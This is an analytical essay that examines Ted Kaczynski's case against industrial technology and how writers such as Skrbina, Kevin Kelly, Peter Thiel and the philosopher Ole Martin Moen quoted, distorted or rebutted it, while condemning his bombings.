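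His evidence is uneven. He lists serious problems, including obesity, depression, road deaths, climate change and extinctions, alongside text messaging and Twitter. He says radiation from mobile phones clearly does some harm, but admits that other studies dispute this. He also cites a survey of 69,000 North Americans in which 51 per cent were "technological pessimists", and infers a widespread and deep-seated feeling that something is wrong. But by his own definition, the pessimists include people who are indifferent to technology.

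The introduction contains very little about what technology has prevented. A fairer account would include a calculation from Kaczynski's July 2005 letter about Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril*. Kurzweil had mentioned that life expectancy in preindustrial Sweden was about 34. Kaczynski objected that this did not mean adults died in their thirties. He took Rousseau's figure that half of French children died before the age of eight, supposed that these children lived for three years on average, and calculated that the others must have lived to about 65, since the average of 3 and 65 is 34. The calculation is rough, as he said, because it applies a French figure to Sweden. It is a fair correction of Kurzweil, but it depends on half of all children dying young, and hunter-gatherers also lost a large share of their children.

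The third step is a forecast. In the same letter, Kaczynski was sceptical of Kurzweil because there had been "too many confident predictions" about technology that never came true. He expected frightening things to happen that nobody could foresee. The same reasoning gives equal reason to doubt a confident prediction that people will end up completely manipulated.

Skrbina's evidence also raises a small difficulty for the fourth step. Kaczynski had told him, with "99.9% certainty", that he would never succeed in curtailing the use of computers in schools across the country. So far Kaczynski has been right. But in the introduction Skrbina reported that schools were "bailing out" of educational technology. A government study of 16 products, covering more than 9,400 pupils, had found no improvement in test scores, and some schools had dropped their laptops. He meant this as evidence against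 the technology, but it is also evidence that institutions sometimes try a technology, find that it doesn't work and give it up. Giving up laptops is much easier than controlling nuclear weapons, but the fourth step is that no reform can be large enough to change the outcome, and Skrbina relies on the letters to show that.

### How the book used respectable names

Skrbina had asked Kaczynski why, if the situation was so urgent, other rational thinkers had not also concluded that revolution was the only option. In his letter of 17 March 2005, Kaczynski replied that the seriousness of the danger and the call for revolution were separate questions. On the danger, he cited Joy's essay and, relying on reviews, two recent books, *Our Final Century* by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and *Catastrophe* by Richard Posner, a conservative American judge.

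He names the same three people in his foreword to *Technological Slavery* to support the claim that technological progress is leading to "inevitable disaster". He wrote that none of them was a radical, and that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason. Rees had in fact devoted his life to astronomy. Their views are reasonable evidence that well-informed people thought the danger was real, but not that they thought disaster was inevitable. According to the review that Kaczynski cited, Rees put the odds that civilisation would survive the century at no better than even, which is alarming but still leaves a good chance of survival.

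Kaczynski knew the difference, since he told Skrbina in the March letter that the people he had named were warning of dangers "in the hope that these can be forestalled". The foreword leaves this out. If these people hoped to forestall the dangers, they accepted neither of the claims for which Kaczynski most needed support: that nobody can control the development of technology, and that only a collapse can avert disaster.

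Joy rejected even more of Kaczynski's case. The manifesto opens by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race", but in the essay Kaczynski cites, Joy wrote that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life".

Kaczynski was mostly unimpressed by Joy's essay. After Skrbina sent him a copy, he replied in August 2004 that it was useful because the fear of "even a distinguished technophile" should help to persuade people. But he thought Joy naive about human nature, and said that the passage on scientific ethics and the Dalai Lama would be funny if the stakes were not so serious. Kaczynski could consistently trust Joy as an engineer about machines and doubt him about politics, but the foreword gives readers only the part of Joy's judgement that Kaczynski found convenient.

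In April 2005 Kaczynski also told Skrbina that he thought a worldwide physical disaster within the next few decades was less likely than Joy and Rees did, though he had no technical expertise. In the foreword he says that disaster of one kind or another "will certainly result", but he counts reducing people to a "degraded and servile condition" as a disaster. His certainty therefore depends heavily on his view of human dignity, which experts on asteroids or computers can't confirm.

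Kaczynski told Skrbina that so few rational people call for revolution because they fear being thought mad, fear hardship and death, cling to their habits, expect the system to collapse anyway, or feel that nothing can be done. He also mentioned a woman in Michigan who hated the technological system and hoped for its collapse. After lightning destroyed equipment at her cabin, she spent three weeks without electricity and wrote to him that she "grew to hate the night". Kaczynski treated her reaction as an obstacle to thinking clearly about revolution, but she could equally have learned what a small part of that revolution would be like. He did not consider that other thinkers might have weighed revolution and decided that it would be worse than the danger from technology.

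The publisher, Feral House, went further than Kaczynski. Its note at the front of the book states that "technophiles" such as Kurzweil and Joy had "expressed their regard" for Kaczynski's writing, but it quotes only Joy. In the quotation, Joy says he felt he could easily have been the next target, and then that Kaczynski is clearly a Luddite but that this does not dismiss his argument. Between those two sentences, Joy had originally written that Kaczynski's actions were "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". The book omits these words without an ellipsis. A line later, it prints an ellipsis where Joy's text has only a semicolon and nothing is missing.

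The note also changes the end of the next sentence. Joy wrote that he saw some merit in the reasoning "in this single passage", but the book replaces "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]". The square brackets signal an alteration, but they normally mark a clarification, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that Joy had limited his praise to three paragraphs. The quotation then skips his discussion of unintended consequences, again without an ellipsis, and resumes with the story of how he showed the passage to his friends.

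Together these changes make a narrow concession from Joy, who was horrified by Kaczynski, read almost like an endorsement. They appear in the publisher's note, and Kaczynski wrote in the same book that he had no control over its promotion and expected some of it to offend him. There is no evidence that he or Skrbina made the cuts, but both knew Joy's essay, and Skrbina continued to recommend the book.

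### The tactics and the "noble cause"

In the introduction, Skrbina called Kaczynski's tactics "deplorable" and said he did not endorse them. He asked readers to firmly separate the crimes from a rational discussion of technology, and argued that ignoring Kaczynski's ideas would solve nothing. Elsewhere in the introduction he was more indulgent, writing that hikers and the Forest Service kept encroaching on Kaczynski in Montana, that this was "a kind of war", and that Kaczynski "began to defend himself". The bombs targeted people at universities, airlines and a computer shop, none of whom had been near his cabin.

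Skrbina also assured readers that the book doesn't advocate violence and discusses it only very indirectly. This is true in a narrow sense, but Kaczynski had told him in January 2005 that he certainly did not believe a revolutionary movement must be nonviolent, and that he was avoiding the subject so the authorities would have no excuse to stop their letters. In July, Kaczynski asked whether the people who carry out technological research, and those who pay for it, were criminals who ought to be punished. The question was hardly abstract, since he had already tried to kill several researchers, but Skrbina doesn't address it in his introduction.

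In 2012 Skrbina told The Chronicle of Higher Education that Kaczynski had "this larger cause, which is a noble cause". The Washington Examiner's *Mich. Prof* quoted the remarks at length under a headline that called the Unabomber "potentially a savior". Skrbina said Kaczynski had sent the bombs mainly to gain leverage to get his manifesto published. He also said that if the threat to the planet or to humanity proved real, there would be no doubt that Kaczynski was right about the technological system.

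These remarks do not strictly contradict the introduction, because a person can pursue a noble cause by deplorable means. If the technological system is a mortal threat, Kaczynski was right to call it one, but that would not justify killing anyone. But Skrbina's account of the motive is wrong, or at least very incomplete. The first bomb exploded in 1978, and Kaczynski did not offer to stop in exchange for publication until 1995. He wrote of revenge in his journal in 1971. Describing 17 years of bombing as a way to find a publisher makes it sound much more purposeful, and a little less hateful, than it was.

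The following March, Skrbina debated the philosopher Peter Ludlow of Northwestern University at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, that attracts many people from the technology industry. The official listing, SXSW's *What Can We Learn from the Unabomber?* (2013), also named Young as a presenter. According to NBC News, 400 or 500 people came. Both philosophers were sceptical about technology, but Ludlow argued that there was nothing to learn from Kaczynski. He attacked the manifesto's logic and its insults to leftists, and compared Kaczynski to the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. He also said that more than five people had turned up only because Kaczynski "had killed a bunch of people".

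Ludlow was probably right about the audience, and Skrbina more or less agreed that people were interested because Kaczynski was a very intelligent killer. But Skrbina thought that the problems of technology needed discussion, and that if Kaczynski could be "one more cause" to discuss them, people should take advantage of it. He pointed to a tradition of doubt about technology that ran from Plato to Ellul. This is a better reason to debate technology than to build the debate around Kaczynski, since readers could learn about the tradition from the other people in it. The comparison with Dahmer was no better as an argument, because it concerned Kaczynski himself and did not address his reasoning.

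By 2015 Skrbina's condemnation had become more grudging. In his reply to two journalists who had written about Kaczynski, he said that Kaczynski's actions, "deplorable though they may have been", had forced the problem of technology into public view. He compared them with an American helicopter attack near Jalalabad in October 2013 that Afghan officials said killed five civilians, three of them children. He wrote that ethics demands consistency and asked why people condemned three killings by an individual so much more than five by an institution.

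A consistent critic could condemn both the Afghan deaths and Kaczynski's murders, but Skrbina contrasted them. He said that nothing could be gained from the Afghan deaths, whereas Kaczynski's actions had led to the release of the manifesto. This comes close to treating publication as a partial justification for murder, even though he called the murders deplorable. He then wrote that people are appalled by Kaczynski "because he won", but the bombings had appalled people for years before any newspaper published the manifesto.

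In April 2019 Skrbina was a guest on Manifold, a podcast hosted by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. The topics Hsu (2019) listed for *Manifold Episode #7* include the deep problems of technological society and whether violent opposition to it is justified.

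## Kevin Kelly and later technologists who cited Kaczynski

Skrbina accepted most of Kaczynski's argument and thought industrial society should end. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, accepted much of Kaczynski's account of how technology develops but thought people were better off with more technology. His book *What Technology Wants* (2010) has a chapter called "The Unabomber Was Right", first published as an essay on his blog, The Technium. Kelly identified Kaczynski in the title, whereas Kurzweil and Joy had named him only after presenting his argument.

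The title misled some people. Boing Boing (2009), a popular group blog, recommended the essay that February. Many commenters reacted without reading it, so the blog soon added a passage in which Kelly says that Kaczynski was wrong to bomb anyone.

Some of Kelly's friends advised him to leave Kaczynski out of the book, and a few were deeply upset that he didn't. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants*, Kelly says he had read almost every book on the philosophy of technology and was "utterly dismayed" to find one of the most astute analyses in the work of a mentally ill murderer. He quoted it at length partly because it made the case for technological autonomy succinctly, and often better than he could. This fairly answers Sale's complaint that the manifesto only repeats Ellul and Mumford, since a short statement of an old idea can still be useful.

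### What Kelly granted

Kelly calls the interconnected system of all technologies the "technium". In *The Unabomber Was Right*, he agrees with Kaczynski that this system is more like an organism than a collection of gadgets, and that it has "its own agenda". He means that technologies make further technologies possible, that large technical systems tend to preserve themselves, and that technology therefore develops in some directions whether or not people want it to.

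One of his examples is the internet, which would be hard to turn off if other people wanted to keep it on. This supports the thesis that nobody controls the overall course of technology, but it doesn't show that technology has an agenda, because the resistance comes from people who like the internet.

Kelly also quoted Kaczynski's paragraph about people drifting into dependence on machines, and found it hard to argue against. Autopilots already flew aircraft, he wrote, and algorithms controlled electrical grids and much of the economy. He expected people to rely on machines more as they built more complicated things. He also agreed that technologies that begin as a choice can become compulsory. Governments now enforce vaccination and sewage treatment, and the more people drive, the harder it is to live without a car.

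Kelly reduced the manifesto to eight steps. In his summary, society has to restrict personal freedom, and technology makes society stronger, which restricts freedom further. Technology also destroys nature, which strengthens technology again. Politics can't stop this process, and any attempt to tame it strengthens it. Kelly's summary concludes that people must push industrial society towards collapse and finish it off before it recovers. The summary is clear, but it leaves out the power process, and therefore what Kaczynski means by freedom.

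Kelly was less careful with one of his quotations. To illustrate Kaczynski's frustration with social rules, he joined sentences from distant parts of the manifesto. In one of them, he inserted "the rules of industrial society" in square brackets as the thing that made life unfulfilling, but Kaczynski was writing about the Industrial Revolution and its consequences, a much larger subject. The last sentence, a list of feelings that includes guilt and self-hatred, comes from Kaczynski's attack on leftists. Kelly presented the whole quotation as an echo of Kaczynski's own troubles, which makes the manifesto look more like a personal grievance than it is.

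### Whether technology adds to freedom

Kelly's main objection is that Kaczynski's first premise is false. He says that adopting a technology closes some options but opens more, so most people end up freer.

Kelly compares his own life with Kaczynski's. Technology lets Kelly work at home, so he can hike in the mountains most afternoons. He can hear a mathematician lecture one day and be in the wilderness of Death Valley the next. Kaczynski could do as he liked in his cabin, but there was little to do, which Kelly compares to being free to hoe potatoes at any hour of the day. Kelly thinks Kaczynski was wrong to believe that great freedom within a few choices was better than modest freedom within a growing number of them.

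This is persuasive on the ordinary idea of freedom, but Kaczynski defines freedom as control, alone or in a small group, over "the life-and-death issues of one's existence", such as food, shelter and defence. He warns readers not to confuse this with permissiveness, and he agrees that modern society is very permissive about anything that doesn't affect how the system runs. Hikes and lectures fit that description. Kelly has his afternoons free because strangers grow his food, and he has almost no say in how they do it. Having more ways to spend an afternoon would not make him free by Kaczynski's standard.

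Another of Kelly's comparisons helps Kaczynski's argument. Kelly calls Kaczynski's Colorado prison cell a "four-star upgrade" on the cabin in material terms, because it was warmer and cleaner and had running water, free food and a much better library. But nobody would say that Kaczynski was freer in prison. A person can have more comfort and more books while other people control his life, and Kaczynski thought everyone in industrial society was in a milder version of this position.

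Kelly's best evidence is migration. He writes that a bright child in a one-room hut in Laos, Cameroon or Bolivia will do everything possible to get to a city. Such children go even though they know they are giving up clean air and the support of a family and a village. He thinks they would find Kaczynski's praise of the life they had just escaped "plain crazy".

Unlike Kelly and most of his readers, these migrants know first-hand what life with very little technology is like, so their choices deserve a lot of weight. But some move for wages, schools or medicine, and others because they can no longer make a living from the land. Kaczynski could say that they are trading freedom for comfort, or that industry had already spoiled the life they left. Poor farmers who owe rent and taxes also already lack the independence he admired in hunter-gatherers. So migration shows that many people prefer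 cities, but not that cities give them more of what Kaczynski calls freedom.

Kelly could have used Kaczynski's own definition of freedom against him. It combines power over the circumstances of one's life with independence from large organisations, and these can conflict. A mother who has her daughter vaccinated against measles gains some power over whether the girl lives, but she relies on a drug company and a health service for the vaccine. Kaczynski would count that dependence as a loss of freedom. He concedes that primitive people were powerless against disease, but answers that they could accept the risk stoically. Stoicism is a way of enduring a lack of control, so it can't make them freer in a sense that requires control. Medicine has given people a great deal of freedom, if freedom means power over life and death.

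Kelly also argues that people's continued embrace of technology proves they have weighed the gains and losses and decided in its favour. This conflicts with what he has already granted. Once it is hard to live without a car, buying one doesn't show that the buyer prefers a world full of cars. He admits that the web of interdependent technologies would be "a type of noose" if people lost more than they gained, but the fact that people are in the web doesn't show that they gain more.

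Kelly considers the reply that the system has brainwashed everyone, and says he would be more inclined to believe it if the system's critics had a clearer alternative. But people could be brainwashed whether or not the critics have one. Kaczynski's car example also doesn't depend on brainwashing, because each buyer in it makes a sensible choice.

The most serious gap in Kelly's answer concerns the future. He concludes that the gains from technology outweigh the alternative "so far". But in the paragraph about dependence on machines, which Kelly couldn't refute, Kaczynski forecasts a time when people can no longer turn back. If he is right, the gains could outweigh the losses for decades and then stop doing so when it is too late. Kelly needs a reason to expect the gains to continue, and their record so far is only weak evidence.

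### The cabin and the alternative to civilisation

Kelly devotes much of the essay to Kaczynski's way of life. Kaczynski filled his cabin with things he had bought, including boots, snowshoes, plastic buckets and explosives, and he restocked his food from supermarkets. Kelly says other opponents of civilisation type their attacks on very fast computers while sipping coffee. But people can depend on a system and still be right that it is harmful, and Kaczynski says they have little choice but to depend on it. His shopping is better evidence about what would follow a collapse, because he was unusually determined and still couldn't, or wouldn't, live entirely without industry during about 25 years in Montana.

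Kelly's account of why Kaczynski became violent is misleading. He quotes a prison interview in which Kaczynski describes walking to a favourite plateau in the summer of 1983, finding a road through the middle of it, and deciding to work on revenge. Kelly finds it easy to sympathise with him. But by the summer of 1983, Kaczynski had already been sending bombs for five years. Kelly also says that Kaczynski killed people to get the manifesto published, which is the mistake Skrbina made in 2012.

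Kelly had also read other opponents of civilisation to find out what they would replace it with. He found plenty of advice on hacking and on bringing down power lines and dams, but very little about life afterwards. The writer Derrick Jensen said he didn't need to provide alternatives, because tribal societies had worked for many thousands of years. Kelly replied that a desirable life without civilisation will never happen because it can't be imagined, and people have never created anything without first imagining it.

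The idea that people must imagine a future before it can come about can't be right if technology develops in ways that nobody intends, as Kelly believes. Cities where most people need a car came about without anyone having to imagine them first, and a society can certainly collapse without a plan. It is more plausible that few people will work for a future they can't picture wanting, which may help explain why the mass attack on industry that Kaczynski hoped for never came.

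Kelly adds that a collapse would kill billions. He thinks the rural poor would fare best because they could most easily go back to hunting and gathering, while people in cities died of hunger and disease. He gives Kaczynski some credit for admitting that many people would die. In another interview from prison, Kaczynski said that working for the collapse meant "in effect you are killing a lot of people", and that he had not seen any other radicals face up to it.

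Kelly had also bet Kirkpatrick Sale $1,000 that civilisation would not collapse by 2020, and it didn't. The result is little evidence for or against Kaczynski's forecast, which covers 2035 to 2095.

### Peter Thiel's use of the power process

Kelly set out Kaczynski's argument and tried to answer it. Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and early Facebook investor, used one idea from the manifesto for a different purpose in *Zero to One* (2014), a book about starting companies.

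Thiel thinks that new businesses should be based on secrets. Chicago Booth's *Peter Thiel on Entrepreneurship* explains that he divides truths into conventional ones that everybody agrees on, mysteries, and secrets people can find out. In his chapter on secrets, these correspond to the easy, the impossible and the hard. According to Fisher's (2019) *Summary of ‘Zero to One’, Chapter 8*, Thiel says Kaczynski believed that people need hard goals to be happy, that only easy and impossible ones are left, and that the remedy is to destroy knowledge and technology. Thiel sees a milder form of this attitude in hipsters with vintage cameras and vinyl records, and in religious fundamentalists, who accept easy truths and divine mysteries but treat anything in between as heresy. Thiel himself thinks that the world still has plenty of hard secrets, and that people who think for themselves can discover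 them.

The manifesto contains a similar division, but Kaczynski was sorting human drives into those that take minimal effort to satisfy, those that take serious effort, and those that can't be satisfied however hard a person tries. He thought modern society had pushed natural drives into the easy and impossible groups. In his view, people still had hard things to do, but the middle group increasingly consisted of artificial drives, such as the scientist's wish to solve a problem that nobody needs solved in order to eat.

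Thiel's remedy is therefore one that Kaczynski had already considered and rejected. An engineer who spends ten years building a company around a secret has a hard goal, but Kaczynski would probably have called the company a surrogate activity. Readers can reasonably consider his test for surrogate activities a poor guide to which goals are worth having, but Thiel's optimism about discoveries doesn't answer Kaczynski's objection.

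Kaczynski is also an odd example of someone who believes little is left to discover. He wanted to stop technology because he expected it to go much further, possibly as far as intelligent machines and redesigned human beings. Someone who knew the manifesto only from *Zero to One* would think he was bored with technology rather than afraid of it. The mistake does little harm to Thiel's argument about innovation, since he could have taken the division into easy, hard and impossible from almost anywhere.

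### Musk's comment and Rogaway's course

On 10 June 2023, the day Kaczynski died, Ashley St. Clair posted the news on Twitter with the manifesto's opening sentence, which calls the Industrial Revolution a disaster for humanity. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied, "He might not be wrong." Taylor (2023), in *‘He might not be wrong’*, reported the remark for Fortune and noted that Musk had given dire warnings of his own.

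Musk didn't say what he thought Kaczynski might have been right about, and he gave no argument to assess. First Curiosity, an entertainment site, connected the reply to his interest in the ethics of artificial intelligence. But the sentence he was answering condemns the whole industrial age, including the factories that build cars and rockets, and doesn't mention AI. Futurism's *Say what again?* pointed out that perhaps nobody alive was more publicly invested in industry than Musk. That makes his remark strange, but not necessarily false.

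St. Clair's quotation also ended just before the sentence in which Kaczynski concedes that the Industrial Revolution greatly increased life expectancy in "advanced" countries. He thought the harm outweighed this benefit, but readers who saw only the opening line wouldn't have known that he acknowledged it.

The newsletter Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new technology, described Kaczynski as an AI doomer and summarised several of his scenarios. It noted that Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work*, published in the same year as the manifesto, also predicted that automation would take people's jobs. Kaczynski's fear was fairly ordinary in 1995, as Rifkin's book illustrates. Dismissing people who worry about AI because Kaczynski did too would be the genetic fallacy.

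Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, assigned the manifesto in his course on ethics and technology, alongside Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy. Kurzweil quotes a paragraph of the manifesto with approval. Students who read both texts can see that Kaczynski uses that paragraph to argue against reform, and ask whether Kurzweil can accept it and still reject Kaczynski's conclusion. Assigning the manifesto doesn't imply that Rogaway agrees with any of it.

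### The letter on mathematics

One of Kaczynski's letters spread online in November 2026, more than three years after his death. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The following week, *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* (Sagar, 2026) reported that people were sharing the letter for its prediction that AI would lead to the demise of "human-centered mathematics".

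Sagar, a critic of Kaczynski, gives the prediction in one sentence, without quoting the letter or saying when Kaczynski wrote it. The date matters because few people in the 1990s expected machines to do original mathematics, but by 2023, when Kaczynski died, the idea was much less surprising. Even then, predicting that it would happen within a few years would have been bold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

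An undated prediction that AI would eventually overtake mathematicians adds little to the manifesto. Kaczynski had already asked readers to suppose that machines could do everything better than people, which would include mathematics.

The proof gives the prediction some support. Alpöge chose the general approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, Post-Postdoc (2026) thought it felt like the beginning of the end of the current era of mathematics. Post-Postdoc argues that good conjectures are scarce, and that mathematicians have usually come up with new ones while struggling with old ones. If machines settle conjectures on an industrial scale, people may lose the struggle that gave them their sense of which questions to ask next.

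That is a plausible way for human mathematics to decline, but it isn't certain. Leading mathematicians were already beginning to understand the proof, and they may find new questions in it. People might also keep doing mathematics for pleasure after machines surpass them, as they do with chess.

Kaczynski might not have been sorry to see human mathematics end. In a letter to a correspondent identified as M. K., he recalled that solving problems had been fun but that pure mathematics was "only a game". He had avoided applied mathematics because it would have helped develop the technological society he hated, and he still didn't understand why mathematicians were content to "fritter away their whole lives" on a game. By his own theory, pure mathematics was a surrogate activity, so a machine that took it over would deprive people of something they didn't really need.

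## Two academic studies: Moen and Fleming

Kurzweil, Joy and Thiel each used a small part of the manifesto for their own purposes. Ole Martin Moen, a Norwegian philosopher, and Sean Fleming, a political theorist, studied all of it. Moen asked whether Kaczynski's argument is any good, while Fleming asked where Kaczynski had found his ideas and what kind of ideology they form. Fleming refers to Moen only in passing, but some of what he found in the archives is directly relevant to Moen's objections.

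### Moen's reconstruction

*The Unabomber's Ethics* appeared in the journal *Bioethics* in 2019. Moen drew on the manifesto and on *Anti-Tech Revolution*, the book Kaczynski published from prison in 2016. He set aside *Technological Slavery*, partly because Kaczynski disliked it and partly because Moen found that the later book treated all its ideas in more detail. As a result, he did not discuss the letters in which Kaczynski answered Skrbina's objections.

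Much of the reconstruction covers the power process, surrogate activities and the car. In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski adds the claim that societies "can never be subject to rational human control". He reasons that tiny causes can have enormous effects, so no society can accurately predict its own behaviour for long, and people cannot control what they cannot predict. He also restates the argument from competition that he had put to Skrbina, using energy as an example. Countries that burn fossil fuels will outgrow countries that limit themselves to renewable sources, and the more restrained countries will even leave their rivals more oil and coal to burn.

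Kaczynski thinks an anti-technology revolution is more likely to succeed than the socialist revolutions of the twentieth century. The socialists had a complicated goal and no clear test of success, and they changed only the structure of society, which other people could change back. Destroying technology is a simple goal, and he believes the result would be permanent. In his plan, a small, committed group would wait for a crisis and then give frightened people a purpose. He thinks its members should be ready to die, like the early Christian martyrs or Islamic suicide bombers, and that even the risk of nuclear war should not stop them.

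According to Moen, to keep industry from returning, the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer with a copy of Wikipedia on it, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would have to do this all over the world at about the same time, because by Kaczynski's reasoning any country that kept its machines would gain an advantage over the rest. Kaczynski also wants the revolutionaries to use modern technology in the struggle and then give it up, which is a strange expectation given that he thinks competition eliminates people who restrain themselves.

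Moen jokes at Kaczynski's expense in a note. Kaczynski had named archaeology and comparative linguistics as sciences with no conceivable relation to human welfare. Moen replies that archaeology would help people re-establish the societies Kaczynski admired, and that comparative linguistics helped to convict him. The second claim is slightly inaccurate, because comparative linguists compare languages rather than one man's turns of phrase, as the investigators did.

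### Which harms count

Moen's main criticism is that Kaczynski relies on values he never defends. Moen begins by objecting that Kaczynski considers only the bad effects of technology. Average life expectancy at birth has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, and Moen attributes much of the increase to fertilisers, chlorinated water, sewers, antibiotics and vaccines. Reading glasses, painkillers and pianos have also improved billions of lives.

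This slightly overstates the omission. Kaczynski concedes at the start of the manifesto that life expectancy has risen. He also considers the objection that hunter-gatherers, who died younger, must have been less secure than modern people, and answers that feeling secure depends less on being safe than on trusting one's own ability to cope. He knows about the benefits but gives them almost no weight. Moen's more serious explanation is that Kaczynski assumes an ethical theory in which these benefits have little or no value.

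Moen finds evidence for this in Kaczynski's remark that early people could accept the risk of disease stoically, and asks why people in industrial societies can't do the same with their problems. Kaczynski's answer is that disease is "no one's fault", whereas other people impose the dangers of technology. Moen replies that fault matters for assigning blame, but that Kaczynski is comparing how well people live. By that measure, two equally hopeless situations should be equally bad, whatever caused them.

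Moen finds the same double standard elsewhere. Kaczynski worries that people depend on power plants that may fail, but not that their ancestors depended on rain that might not come. He objects to oppression by bureaucracies but not by tribes, and to tedious office work but not to tedious preindustrial work. As Moen acknowledges, Kaczynski did not think early societies were idyllic. He wrote a long essay against anarchists who did, but he did not count the hardships of those societies in the same way as modern ones.

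A defender of Kaczynski could reasonably reply that he was measuring freedom, not welfare. Many philosophers think that only other people can take away someone's liberty. Isaiah Berlin, for example, held that a man who cannot jump ten feet into the air lacks an ability but is not politically unfree. On this view, a traveller is less free if a guard blocks his way, but not if a river does. Kaczynski also gives a psychological reason for the distinction, which Moen leaves out. Just after the words about disease, he writes that people feel frustrated, humiliated and angry when others impose a danger on them. This is a claim about welfare, and it is probably true of many people.

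But the defence fits badly with Kaczynski's belief in technological autonomy. He says that nobody chose to build a world in which most people need a car. If so, a pedestrian stuck at the traffic lights is in much the same position as a farmer waiting for rain, because neither can blame anyone in particular. Kaczynski needs technology's harms to come from other people's decisions when he compares it with disease, but from a process that nobody directs when he argues against reform. He could reply, correctly, that many small decisions add up to a harm that nobody planned. But that leaves people with nobody to be angry at, so stoicism seems as sensible for traffic as for disease.

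The appeal to freedom also doesn't show that welfare is unimportant. A mother whose child dies of smallpox may be no less free than before, but a comparison of the two ways of life has to include her loss.

Moen's third example, the freedom to leave society, is less fair to Kaczynski. The manifesto grants that no law stops people from living in the wild. Moen thinks this should count in industrial society's favour, especially as Kaczynski had used that freedom himself. But he quotes Kaczynski as saying that the value of this opportunity "is destroyed by the very fact that society gives it to them", since people who accept it are still on a leash. Moen concludes that nothing industrial society does could satisfy Kaczynski, who thinks it contaminates even what it leaves alone.

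The two remarks come three paragraphs apart in the manifesto, and Moen joined them by inserting "to move into the wild" in square brackets. Kaczynski was writing about an opportunity to go through the power process, which he imagines a well-meaning society trying to provide. His reply about living in the wild is that very little wild country is left. This is a reasonable practical answer, although his own 25 years in Montana count somewhat against it.

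A narrower form of the objection still holds after the correction. If any autonomy that society gives people leaves them on the leash, no reform could satisfy Kaczynski, however much freedom it brought. He has then ruled out reform before looking at any evidence about whether it works.

### From facts to revolution

Moen thinks readers easily miss these values because both of Kaczynski's books are so full of facts. But facts about cars and depression cannot by themselves show that people ought to destroy industry. Skrbina's five-step version of the argument has a similar gap. The argument also needs a view about what is worth having and how much people may sacrifice to get it.

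A rough calculation makes Moen's point clearer. Suppose attempting a revolution would do harm *C*, counting lives and everything else people value, while success would bring a gain *G* and has probability *p*. The attempt is justified only if *p* × *G* is greater than *C*. By ordinary standards *C* is huge, because it includes the people who would starve and the medicine that survivors would lose, so even a very good result would have to be quite likely. But if industrial life contains almost nothing worth having, and the suffering of a struggle for freedom hardly counts, *C* becomes very small, and an attempt with a one in a thousand chance of success might make sense.

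Moen compares Kaczynski's proposed revolution to an escape from a concentration camp, which prisoners may reasonably attempt even if they will probably fail, since everything good is outside. He thinks the comparison explains why Kaczynski, who was so pessimistic about politics, proposed a plan that depends on disciplined revolutionaries all over the world. Kaczynski could propose it without expecting success, as long as he believed that any bombed-out world was better than any technological civilisation that might replace the present one.

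Moen calls this a hypothesis, and it may be right about Kaczynski's state of mind. But Moen does not discuss Kaczynski's argument that a collapse is likely anyway and will be worse the later it comes. People with ordinary values could accept that argument if they believed the forecast, so the step from facts to revolution does not have to depend entirely on Kaczynski's values. However, the argument requires a confident prediction about industrial society, and Kaczynski argues in *Anti-Tech Revolution* that nobody can make one.

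Moen also exaggerates when he says that Kaczynski is never explicit about his ethical standards, since the manifesto puts freedom and dignity above a long life. But Kaczynski gives almost no reason why people who rank these differently should agree with him, and Moen is right that the ranking needs a defence. He is also right that it is hard to tell what Kaczynski ultimately valued. Moen suggests it was naturalness, struggle, freedom, fulfilment or some mixture of them.

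Moen ends by challenging Kaczynski's admirers either to defend his values or to show that his conclusion follows from more ordinary ones. An admirer might reply that Moen doesn't argue for his own even-handed standard either, but Kaczynski needs a much better argument than Moen does because he is asking other people to die for his values. The second option looks more promising, since someone with ordinary values could say that artificial intelligence threatens to kill everyone. The admirer would still have to show that a revolution would reduce that danger, and a revolution that risks nuclear war might well increase it.

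### What Moen keeps

Moen rejects the double standard, but he thinks a good deal of the manifesto's case against technology remains even when one weighs harms and benefits by the same measure. He argues that people do not know what a technology will do, just as nobody could have known that the printing press would set off the Reformation or that the industrial revolution would lead to the rise of communism. Even if people did know, they would find it hard to act together, because groups that hold back from a new technology lose ground to groups that don't. Each group therefore has an incentive to use it before anyone can regulate it properly.

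Moen concedes too much to Kaczynski by agreeing that control requires prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, because it responds to the temperature as it changes. Governments often control technologies similarly, by noticing a harm and changing the rules, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. This approach fails when the first serious harm is irreversible.

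The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu worry about harms of that kind, and Moen finds it notable that they share some of Kaczynski's concerns. Both favour using technology to enhance human beings, which Kaczynski hated. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. On Moen's reading, he fears, as Kaczynski did, that an arms race will lead people to use powerful systems before they know how to handle them. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that people evolved in small tribes with spears and clubs, and that the short-sightedness, aggression and xenophobia they still have could be catastrophic when combined with modern weapons. Moen writes that Savulescu and Kaczynski both see a mismatch between people and the future, but that Kaczynski finds fault with the future rather than with people.

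Moen names Joy as an early example of the same overlap. In a note, he quotes Joy's concession to Kaczynski but leaves out the words that limit it to a single passage. He marks the omission and keeps Joy's condemnation of the bombings, so he treats Joy much more fairly than the publisher of *Technological Slavery* did. Still, readers of the note could think Joy approved of more of the manifesto than he did.

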